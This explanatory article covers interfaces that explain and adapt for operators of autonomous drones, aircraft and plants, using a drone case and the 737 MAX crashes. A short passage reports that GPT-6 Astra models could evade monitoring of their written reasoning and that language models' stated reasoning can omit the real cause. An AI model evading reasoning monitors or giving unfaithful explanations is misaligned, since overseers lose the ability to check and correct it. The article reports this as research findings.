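# Explainable and adaptive interfaces for operators of safety-critical autonomous systems: ethical judgement, compliance and accountability

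## What are explainable and adaptive interfaces, and what are they for?

An explainable interface shows the person supervising an autonomous machine why the machine did something or proposes to do it. An adaptive interface automatically changes what it shows, or how much control it leaves to the person, as the situation or the person's state changes. One display can do both. Users of these interfaces supervise drones, ships, aircraft, road vehicles, power grids and industrial robots that mostly run themselves.

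Operators have little to do for long stretches. Then, at a moment they did not choose, they have to understand a situation that software has been handling without them, decide whether to step in, and answer for the result. Designers hope that a better display will make this job doable. There are old and fairly good reasons to doubt that, which have more to do with the job than with the display.

### The machine and its operator

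These machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software in them senses and acts on the physical world. The US standards agency NIST gives two definitions in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*. One includes human components alongside the digital and physical ones, while the other mentions only computation and physical processes. The difference matters for accountability, because a missed warning is the operator's mistake if the operator is outside the system, but a system fault if the operator is a component, with the screen a likely cause.

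The operator is the person who watches an autonomous system and can step in, while a computer controls it from moment to moment. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Explainable and adaptive interfaces mostly support monitoring, diagnosing and intervening.

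Operators also differ in what the machine can do without them. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) distinguishes systems with a human *in* the loop, which rely on a person to decide at key points, from systems with a human *on* the loop, which run by themselves under a supervisor who can take control. An operator who is looking at another screen holds up any action that needs approval, but an action that the operator can only interrupt goes ahead.

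### An invented case: the weakening rotor

In a hypothetical case, an operator oversees a fleet of delivery drones. One drone, carrying urgent medical supplies over a town, has a weakening rotor. It can land at once in an empty field, which would make the patient wait 40 minutes longer, or fly on with a 1 in 500 chance of falling on a busy street. The system recommends flying on, and the operator has 30 seconds to decide.

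At odds of one in 500, a company that faced this choice 500 times and always flew on should expect about one drone to come down on a busy street. If all that matters is expected harm, flying on is right whenever a fall would be less than 500 times as bad as the delay. But the display's numbers don't measure either harm. A forty-minute delay might not hurt the patient at all or might kill them, and the drone might hit tarmac or a child. So even with a perfectly accurate display, the operator still has to judge how bad each harm would be.

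### Why automation makes the remaining job harder

The classic argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks and little support for them. This leads to her main irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

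The most obvious loss is the operator's skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. But manual skill decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because it develops through use and feedback. The machine usually hands over control when something is already wrong, and the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

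Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarms fail. The traditional fix is to make operators keep a written log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

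Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so no one can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether the decision is acceptable, but the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for such decisions.

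This is a slightly smaller problem in the drone case than in her plants. The operator certainly cannot recompute the 1 in 500 in half a minute, but a person is not obviously worse than the software at judging whether a 1 in 500 risk to people on a street is worth 40 minutes to a patient. The operator can only make that judgement if the display shows the figure.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem can no longer be controlled. A drone's flight software might do this by driving the healthy rotors harder, so that the aircraft looks steady on the screen until it has no thrust to spare. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she would have let the machine do it without an operator's approval. Her example of a process that can't be shut down this way was an aircraft in flight.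 The drone falls between these cases because it can stop, but the patient suffers if it does.

In all this, the operator loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The drone operator has 30 seconds, while also looking after a fleet. In a modelling study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014), the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67% once the model included the time that drones spend waiting for the operator's attention. Lost situation awareness was the main source of delay. Even where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the drop was 36%, which would reduce ten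 drones to about six. These predictions come from a simulation, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the ranking of causes.

Human crews can repair such lapses in ways that screens cannot. *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) revisits a simulated Boeing 727 flight in which the captain failed to read back a new radio frequency. The first officer looked at him, saw that he looked puzzled and supplied the number. An ordinary warning panel cannot detect that its reader is puzzled, which is one reason to make it adaptive.

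Bainbridge's *Ironies* is five pages long and argues from other people's studies, some of them preliminary, so it is better read as a diagnosis than as a measurement. It predates today's AI, but the diagnosis is still relevant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's claim that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for AI, where using the systems may erode the expertise needed to oversee them.

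Misuse is accepting advice that is wrong, and disuse is rejecting advice that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it, leads to misuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present, which is close to disuse. A display that simply makes operators more trusting will reduce disuse but increase misuse, and one that makes them more suspicious will do the reverse. Both terms assume that the advice is either right or wrong. Following the drone's recommendation is plainly misuse if the 1 in 500 figure is a miscalculation, but the term is not much help if the figure is correct and the disagreement is over how much risk a street full of strangers should have to bear.

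### What the interface can change

An explanation is the reason the interface gives for what the system did or proposes. For the drone, it might read: "Fly on. Landing delays the patient by 40 minutes; the risk of a fall on a busy street is 1 in 500." The explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the recommendation. If the software was instead following a company target for on-time deliveries, the explanation would be unfaithful even if every number in it were true.

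The transparency level is how much of the system's goals, reasons and forecasts the interface displays. At a low level, the operator sees only "Fly on". A higher level adds the goal of reaching the patient in time and the reason for not landing. A still higher level adds a forecast of how the risk grows as the rotor weakens. More transparency is not always better. It takes longer to read, and Bainbridge speculated about how much operators would learn if the display presented a process so well that they never had to think.

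The software makes the changes in an adaptive interface, while the operator makes them in an adaptable one. When the rotor alarm arrives, an adaptive interface might clear the healthy drones off the screen and enlarge the map under the failing one. In an adaptable interface, the operator might press a key to do the same. Adaptation can also shift control between the operator and the computer. Bainbridge described a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions once an operator who was steering manually had one other task waiting, or once an operator using an autopilot had three.

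She was wary of displays that change on their own. She wrote that nobody knew how confused operators would be by changes outside their control, and that a display that is ideal in normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. But an adaptable display adds work, because operators have to ask for a different view at the moment when they have least time. She advised keeping at least one source permanently available for each type of information that operators cannot easily derive from another. As Pfister notes, software that adapts to the operator also has to monitor their state and workload, which can mean collecting sensitive data such as heart rate.

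### Human oversight and its layers

Regulators and researchers call the operator's wider role human oversight. Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, define it as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight succeeds when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

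"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it, so a person who happens to be sitting near the screen does not count. Because oversight is judged by harm, an overseer's presence alone does not show that it works. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. A better display helps mostly with understanding, so it does not help an operator who lacks the authority to land the drone.

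Gaube and colleagues split oversight into at least three layers, and their air traffic control example makes clear how different the information needs are:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A controller sees a proposed flight path and accepts, modifies or overrides it, or temporarily switches the function off.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns and changes the system. Engineers need the intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates and waypoint calculations behind a bad prediction.
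- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. Officers work from audit reports, replay tools and logs that nobody can alter, and they can suspend a system.

In the drone company, the operator with 30 seconds works in the real-time layer. An engineer who notices that one type of rotor keeps weakening works in the systemic layer, and an officer who checks whether flights over busy streets break the rules works in the compliance layer. The layers overlap a bit. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but their air traffic example includes scheduled audits and reviews after incidents. The layers matter for interface design because the operator's screen is only one of several ways to view the same machine.

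### Three purposes that pull apart

People want these interfaces to support ethical judgement, compliance and accountability. These three aims require different things at different times, so grouping them together as "transparency" obscures their differences.

To make an ethical judgement, the operator has to know who bears which risk while there is still a choice to make. For compliance, the maker must be able to demonstrate that the interface has certain properties on every flight it might have to handle, for example that the rotor warning always appears or that the command to land always works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, is one source of such duties. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to give reasons for an outcome and to bear its consequences. It requires a decision record, the stored data from which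 an investigator can reconstruct a decision and what the operator saw when making it.

The one-line explanation above works fairly well for a 30-second judgement, since it covers both the patient's delay and the danger to the street. But if it disappears as soon as the operator answers, it is useless for accountability unless a copy is saved. If software also rewrites the line each time, the maker will struggle to show in advance that it will always include the risk figure.

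If the interface showed a full trace of sensor readings, software versions and time stamps, it would help an investigator, but the operator wouldn't have time to read it before the drone crossed the street. A large warning with a "confirm" button and no reasons might satisfy a checklist that asks for a warning and a human decision. But it would also record the operator as agreeing to something they had no means of judging, which is how overseers become what Gaube and colleagues call scapegoats.

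Showing the short explanation on the screen and storing the full trace works reasonably well for a fixed display. An adaptive display complicates this because the sensor data no longer determine what the operator saw. Suppose that ten seconds into the emergency, the software shrinks the map to make room for a rotor gauge, and the street is no longer shown. An investigator with the complete sensor log could establish that the street was crowded, but not that it had disappeared from the operator's screen.

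## What should an explanation tell the operator, and can it be trusted?

The drone's one-line explanation gives the operator the 40-minute delay and the 1 in 500 risk. It doesn't show where the risk figure came from, how uncertain it is, or whether the drone could land anywhere besides the empty field. Designers can fill these gaps by displaying more of the software's reasoning, or they can display the drone's physical state in enough detail that the operator depends less on that reasoning.

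### Goals, reasons and forecasts

A widely used model for displaying the reasoning comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model, which sorts what an "agent" (software or a robot that pursues goals by itself) should display into three levels. They match the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. For the drone, the levels might read:

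- Level 1, goals and plans: "Delivering urgent medical supplies. Rotor 3 is losing thrust. Proposed action: fly on."
- Level 2, reasons: "Landing in the field makes the patient wait 40 minutes longer. The planner considered no other landing site. The other rotors can carry the load for now."
- Level 3, forecasts and their uncertainty: "Arrival in 6 minutes. Risk of a fall on the busy street: 1 in 500, but possibly as high as 1 in 100, because there is little test data on rotors in this state."

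The uncertainty in level 3 could change the decision. If the risk is 1 in 500, flying on minimises expected harm only if a fall is less than 500 times as bad as the delay. If the risk is really 1 in 100, that limit drops to 100 times. An operator who sees only the single figure can't know that the risk might be five times higher.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an interface could skip level 2 when time is short, because the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. This probably suits a 30-second decision, but the drone operator would not learn that the planner had considered only one landing site.

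The main example is a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its planning software represents the mission as states, actions and events, and a separate module turns the events into a display. The robot should also report what it does not know, such as where it could find cover from enemy fire. Similarly, the drone might report "No data on how many people are in the street", which would help the operator more than another decimal place in the risk estimate.

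A longer explanation does not always tell the operator more. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed experiments on agent transparency displays and found mixed results for the most detailed ones. In one experiment, the shortest message was "Change to convoy path recommended". A fuller version added the reason, dense fog, and the fullest added that the report was an hour old. The fog might have lifted or got worse since then, so the extra detail left the operator unsure of the current conditions.

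Probabilities are also hard to display well. Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers, but say that research has not settled which format is best. They also advise military designers to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. This advice is doubtful for a drone flying over a town, because "99.8% chance of safe delivery" is equivalent to a 1 in 500 chance of failure but omits the people in the street, who never agreed to the mission.

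The wording can influence the decision even if it mentions them. People choosing between losses often gamble to avoid a certain one. The drone's message presents landing as a certain loss of 40 minutes, which would make the operator more likely to fly on. But people also misjudge very small probabilities, so the net effect is hard to predict without testing the exact wording.

Reasons are most useful when the operator can correct them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to two-way communication, in which an operator who sees the constraints behind a plan can tell the agent to ignore one. Suppose the drone operator knows that an ambulance is parked beside the field, so the 40-minute delay might be only 10 minutes and landing would look much better. To notice and correct the error, the operator needs a display that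 gives the delay as a reason and software that accepts a new figure.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If the display shows that the agent is unreliable, operators should trust the agent less.

### Showing the process itself

All three levels describe the situation as the software has modelled it. If the model is wrong, the goals, reasons and forecasts can be consistent with each other and still mislead the operator. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) developed a different approach for industrial plants. An ecological interface displays the physical limits and options of the process, so that the operator can judge it without relying on the machine's reasons.

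They worried most about events that are new to operators and that designers did not foresee. These events cause the worst accidents, and nobody can write an explanation for them in advance. But a working system obeys constraints, which are relations between its variables, and a fault breaks at least one of them. To notice the break, an operator has to see every variable in the relation. Since nobody knows beforehand which relation will fail, the display has to show the variables in every relation that matters to the system's goals.

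A healthy drone rotor produces a predictable amount of thrust for a given amount of electrical power. A weakening rotor produces less thrust for the same power. The flight software can compensate with the other rotors, so a screen that shows only height and speed looks normal. A plot of power against thrust would show the weakening rotor drifting away from the others, perhaps before any alarm. A second graphic could compare the thrust available with the thrust the drone needs to stay up, and a map could shade everywhere the drone can still reach. The operator might then spot a landing site missing from the planner's list, such as an empty car park next to the hospital.

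Vicente and Rasmussen organise such displays in what they call an abstraction hierarchy. For industrial plants it has five levels, and each describes the same system in different terms:

| Level | In the drone |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver the supplies without hurting anyone |
| Flows and balances | Thrust against weight, battery energy against distance |
| General functions | Lifting, steering, navigating |
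| Components | Condition of each rotor, motor and battery |
| Appearance and location | Where the parts are, and where the drone is |

Each level is a means to the one above it, so an operator can start with the delivery at risk, see that there is too little thrust, and then look only at the parts that produce thrust.

Vicente and Rasmussen use the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a cautionary example. Operators there judged how much water was in the cooling system by the level in one tank, the pressuriser. This worked in normal conditions, but once the coolant began to boil, the level was no longer a valid sign, and the operators inferred that the pressuriser held plenty of water when it held mostly steam. The gauge followed what Vicente and Rasmussen elsewhere call the single-sensor-single-indicator approach. A display of the relation between temperature and pressure would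 have let the operators see that the coolant had reached boiling point.

An incomplete decision aid can be worse than none. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on management decisions in which people given a deliberately incomplete decision tree did worse than people given no tree, because they treated the tree as complete. In a related study of fault diagrams, technical experts overlooked the missing branches just as novices did. Any explanation that offers two options, such as "land in the field or fly on", carries the same risk.

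Vicente and Rasmussen list several limits of the approach. Designers can only display constraints they know about, sensor readings are noisy, and some variables have no sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen also left open whether the approach would work outside industrial plants. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in a review that designers have since used it in many other domains, although wide use does not prove that it works equally well in all of them. The drone shows another limit, because there are good equations for thrust but none for how urgently a patient needs a medicine.

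An ecological display works better when nobody planned for the event, when the operator has reason to doubt the software, and when there is time to look. The SAT levels work better when the operator has to switch quickly between many machines and the fault is a known type. Only the SAT levels can show what the software is about to do and which goal it is following, such as a company target for on-time deliveries, which a plot of thrust would not reveal. For the drone, a sensible screen would combine the short explanation with the thrust reserve and the map of reachable landing sites.

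### Where the reasons come from

Whether an explanation is faithful depends largely on how the software produces it. The safest source is a planner or a set of rules that engineers wrote by hand. If the rule is "land when the thrust reserve falls below 10%", the interface can print the rule and the reading that triggered it. If a planner scores the options, the interface can print the scores.

This can still go wrong if the printed text omits or mislabels a term. Suppose the planner counts the patient's delay as 1 unit of harm and a fall as 600. Flying on has an expected harm of 600 ÷ 500 = 1.2 units and landing has 1, so the planner recommends landing. Suppose the company then adds a penalty of 0.5 for late deliveries. The total for landing rises to 1.5, and the planner recommends flying on. If the screen shows "Fly on: the delay to the patient outweighs the risk", the explanation is unfaithful,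 because without the penalty the planner would recommend landing. Engineers can test for this by removing a factor and running the planner again.

Software can also explain a choice by comparing it with the option it rejected. It works out one plan for landing and another for flying on, then reports the differences. This suits an operator who wants to know "why not land?" The explanation can include the level of risk at which the recommendation would change. In the example, the planner would recommend landing if the risk rose above 1 in 400. Without the company's penalty, that threshold would be 1 in 600, so an engineer who knew the intended weights could spot the discrepancy.

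The weakness of a comparison is that it depends on which alternative somebody picks. Flying on looks good compared with landing in a field 40 minutes from the patient, but might look reckless compared with landing in a car park by the hospital. A comparison can also list differences that played no part in the decision. Landing might save battery, for example, but that is not a reason if the planner gives battery use no weight.

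The number is harder to explain when a learned model produces it. Suppose a neural network estimates the 1 in 500 risk from vibration, temperature and electrical current. The network has no written rule for the interface to display, so engineers use attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to the output. A simple version replaces one reading with a normal value and runs the network again. If a normal vibration reading lowers the estimate to 1 in 5,000 and a normal temperature barely changes it, the interface reports vibration as the main cause.

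But vibration and current usually rise together in a failing rotor. Changing one without the other creates a combination that may not have appeared in the training data, so the network's output may mean very little. The result also depends on what counts as a "normal" value. For images, attribution methods usually produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they could not have been explaining what the networks had learned.

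Explanations written by a language model can be the easiest to read but also the least dependable. When the model turns the planner's log into a sentence, it can omit a factor or invent one. Engineers can automatically check the numbers in the sentence against the log, but omissions are harder to catch. If the language model made the decision itself, there may be no log to check. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

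In September 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The finding came largely from tests that instructed the models to do so. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that the successor model is better at evading monitoring in some tests. These findings concern language models, and most control software for drones, aircraft and power grids works differently.

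### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the opaque model unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, the operator can't tell whether the current case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

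Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often as accurate as others when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful measurements. In her best-known example, a few short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts use. For the rotor, a scorecard that adds points for vibration, temperature and current might well be as accurate as a neural network, and the operator could read the reason directly from the points.

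The argument is much weaker for cameras and other rich sensors. Detecting whether the field is empty depends on patterns across millions of individually meaningless pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that reliably finds a child in long grass. Rudin's answer is to build networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. These have worked on tasks such as identifying bird species. But what counts as similar is still determined inside the network, and telling birds apart in photographs is very different from finding people from a moving drone in bad light.

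Designers can confine the problem to perception by using a neural network to interpret the camera images and a readable planner to make the decisions. The planner's explanation would then be faithful to its input, such as "field empty", but would not show whether the field was empty. To check that, the operator needs the camera image next to the claim. Rudin's argument is convincing for decisions and for simple measurements like those from the rotor, and anyone who uses an opaque model there should have to justify it. Perception still needs opaque models.

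### What the 737 MAX pilots were not told

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when the crew lacks even level 1 information. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

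Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or training. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that the regulator had agreed to leave it out at Boeing's request. The cockpit also had no indication that MCAS was active. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them, but it also turns by itself in normal flight.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the crew pulled it back up, until they lost control. The investigators concluded that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for the crew to respond properly.

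Most 737 MAX aircraft also lacked a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Two sensors on the same nose should roughly agree, and the alert is a very small piece of ecological design because it shows when that constraint is broken. But the software enabled it only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The House committee found that Boeing learned of the fault in 2017 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the regulator.

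The alert might not have saved flight 610 once it was in the air, since it would not have told the crew that MCAS existed. The Indonesian investigators pointed to an earlier opportunity, on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. Because no alert appeared, that crew had none to report, and the mechanics lacked that clue to the faulty sensor. The crew landed safely without knowing about MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but this depended on their working out what to do while several other warnings were going off.

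Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore never faced the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the failure also sets off.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond to the unwanted trim. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same problem and switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. Power to the trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) blamed MCAS and its reliance on one sensor. The US safety board agreed about MCAS,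 but objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, especially its speed. On either account, the crew of flight 302 knew more than the Lion Air crew, but they learned it too late and in too little detail to regain control.

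## How does an interface decide what to show and when?

The crew of flight 302 had to recall the advice about unwanted trim while they were losing control of the aircraft. Adaptive interfaces are meant to show operators the right information when they need it and keep the rest out of the way. To do this, the software has to estimate the state of both the machine and the operator, and it needs a rule for deciding what to show, and when, based on that estimate.

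### The adaptation loop

Engineers often build adaptive systems around a loop that they call MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. For the drone operator's display, one pass through the loop might go like this:

1. The software senses the task and the operator. It reads rotor thrust, speed and distance to the busy street from the drone, and gaze direction, response times and perhaps heart rate from the operator.
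2. It estimates the state of both. The thrust reserve is falling, the operator's workload is probably high, and the operator has not looked at this drone for 20 seconds.
3. It chooses a change from a list that the designers allow, such as highlighting the rotor, adding a line of explanation, hiding the healthy drones or taking over a routine task.
4. It applies the change and starts again, because the new display alters what the operator looks at and how busy they are.

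Estimating the operator's workload is the weak step, because workload can't be measured as directly as thrust can. Researchers often use a questionnaire, such as NASA-TLX, but operators can't fill one in during an emergency. The software has to infer workload from signs like slow responses or changes in heart rate, which have other causes too. For example, an operator who takes five seconds to answer may be overloaded or just thinking.

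The software and the operator also work at different speeds, and Pfister wants designers to plan for this problem from the start. Flight software can correct a rotor many times a second, but a person needs several seconds to read a sentence, so a display that updated as fast as the software would be unreadable.

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adapts the loop to explanations, with the steps monitor, analyse, build and explain. The analysis determines whether anyone needs an explanation. To build one, the software finds the system's current state in an "explanation model" and traces the events that led there. It then uses a second model, which describes what the recipient knows, to present the result. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) points out that separating building from presenting allows different explanations for different people. The drone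 operator could get one line, while the engineer gets the full sequence of readings.

If the drone does something that is not in the explanation model, the software cannot explain it straight away. The 2019 design updates the model by machine learning or by asking experts, but this is little help to an operator who has only 30 seconds. In that case, the display should state that no explanation is available and show the physical readings instead.

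### What triggers a change

Designers can set off a change in roughly four ways:

- An event, such as the rotor alarm. This is simple and predictable, but it only covers events that somebody thought of.
- A threshold, such as a thrust reserve below 15%. This can catch a slow decline before any alarm, if the designers picked a sensible number.
- The operator's state, such as high workload or a long time without looking at the drone. Researchers have tried this kind of trigger on pilots. It depends on the shaky estimate in step 2.
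- A predicted error. If the operator is about to confirm "Fly on" without having looked at the risk figure, the software can bring the figure forward. This is the most useful trigger when it works and the most irritating when it doesn't.

The software can also warn the operator before there is a decision to make. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, worked out when to warn people of an upcoming task, using a scenario in which a human and a robot deliver goods together. A message such as "Rotor 3 is weakening; you may need to choose a landing site in two minutes" would give the drone operator time to rebuild some situation awareness. But if most of these warnings aren't followed by a task, the operator will learn to ignore them.

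Any trigger that compares a fluctuating number with a fixed limit needs a margin. Suppose the display switches to a sparse layout whenever estimated workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, is above 70. If four readings taken a second apart are 68, 72, 69 and 71, the layout changes three times in three seconds. Engineers fix this with two limits, as in a thermostat. The display might switch to the sparse layout above 75 and return to the full one only below 60, so none of those four readings would change the layout.

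The gap between the limits has to be wider than the noise and the effect of the switch combined, because changing the layout itself changes workload. If the workload estimate reaches 76, for example, the sparse layout might bring it down to 64. If the full layout were set to return below 70, it would come straight back, push workload up to 76 and trigger the sparse layout again, even with perfect sensors. However, a wide gap keeps the display sparse for a while after the operator has time for more. Designers can also impose a minimum time between layout changes, but a new safety warning should never have to wait for it.

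### When an explanation is worth the time

A trigger only establishes that the display could change. For an explanation, there is a simple rule for whether it should. Show the explanation if

p × g × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, g is the gain in the operator's chance of catching the error, H is the harm if nobody catches it, c is the cost of a second's delay and t is the reading time in seconds. The left side is the harm that the explanation can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what reading it costs.

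Suppose H is 100 units of harm. A full explanation takes 8 seconds to read and raises the chance of catching an error by 0.3. A short one takes 3 seconds and raises it by 0.2. The net benefit of each is then:

| Situation | Full explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, c = 0.1 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 |
| p = 0.1, c = 0.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| p = 0.02, c = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

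When the penalty for delay is low, the full explanation is better. When the penalty per second is five times as high, because the drone is nearing the street or other drones are waiting, only the short explanation is worth reading. The two are equally good when this penalty, c, is 0.2.

The last row is worrying because the advice is wrong 10% of the time, but the software estimates 2%. It therefore withholds the full explanation, which was worth 2.2 units, because the estimated benefit is smaller than the estimated burden. The operator then doesn't see the explanation that would reveal the software's overconfidence. The short explanation still narrowly qualifies here, but at an estimate of 1% the software would withhold it too.

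To fix this, the interface should base p on how often past recommendations were wrong, not on the software's own confidence. If recommendations with a stated error rate of 2% have been wrong 10% of the time, it should use 10%. If there is little test data for a rotor's current state, it should use the high end of the estimated range for p. The operator should also be able to open the full explanation, whatever the rule recommends.

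The other inputs are also hard to obtain. Measuring g requires giving operators wrong advice in a simulator and counting how often they catch it with and without the explanation. The value of g could be negative if a fluent explanation makes bad advice more convincing. The rule also leaves out the chance that an explanation leads the operator to reject good advice. It assigns no value to an explanation that helps the operator judge a correctly estimated risk of 1 in 500, because there is no error to catch.

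*PRISM* (2026) describes software assistants that decide whether to offer unprompted help by estimating the probability that the user needs it and the probability that the user would accept it. When the decision is close, the software spends longer on it. This would suit an operator's interface if the extra time were only a fraction of a second. But it would be a mistake to withhold warnings that the operator is unlikely to accept, because an operator who is certain that flying on is safe will probably dismiss a warning and may be the person who most needs it.

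### Checking every path in advance

The rule treats every second of delay as equally harmful. But the harm can jump, for example when the drone passes the last point from which it can reach the field. Probabilistic model checking can account for this. Engineers describe the system as a set of states, with the probability of moving from each state to the next, and a program calculates the chance of each outcome over all possible paths, including rare ones that a batch of random simulations might miss.

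*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to operators who supervise a system and can override it. It describes an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which include delay and the possibility that the operator judges badly. A companion paper, *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020), covers operators who have to carry out actions that the software can't, such as physical changes. It uses PRISM-games, a tool that models chance events and several players with different goals, and can work out a strategy for a player (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017, *PRISM-games*). In this model, explaining is one more move available to the software, alongside its ordinary ways of adapting.

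The model represents the operator as a set of probabilities. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, drew on a scheme with three parts: opportunity (whether the person is in a position to act), willingness (whether they will act) and capability (whether the action will work). An explanation mainly raises capability.

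In the drone example, suppose the recommendation to fly on is wrong, and the operator catches the error 40% of the time without an explanation and 70% of the time with the full one. If there is a 10% chance that the drone moves out of reach of the field during the 8 seconds of reading, the explanation still leads to a successful landing 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time, so the software should show it. If that chance is 50%, the figure drops to 35%, which is worse than the 40% without an explanation. A model checker does this calculation for each state the drone could be in, including states in which the operator has to make several decisions in a row.

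The calculation is exact for the model, but the model may not describe the operator accurately. If the explanation actually raises the catch rate only to 45%, then with the 10% risk it leads to a landing 40.5% of the time, and almost none of the benefit remains.

Garlan and Schmerl (2020), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, illustrate the method with a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood it with requests. The decision to explain depends on the operator's capability and the burden of the explanation. In a later summary under the same title, Garlan and Schmerl (2022) report an evaluation on a realistic industrial control system. Neither summary mentions a trial with operators, so these examples are much stronger evidence that engineers can compute when to explain than that operators would perform better as a result.

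### Estimating trust and workload

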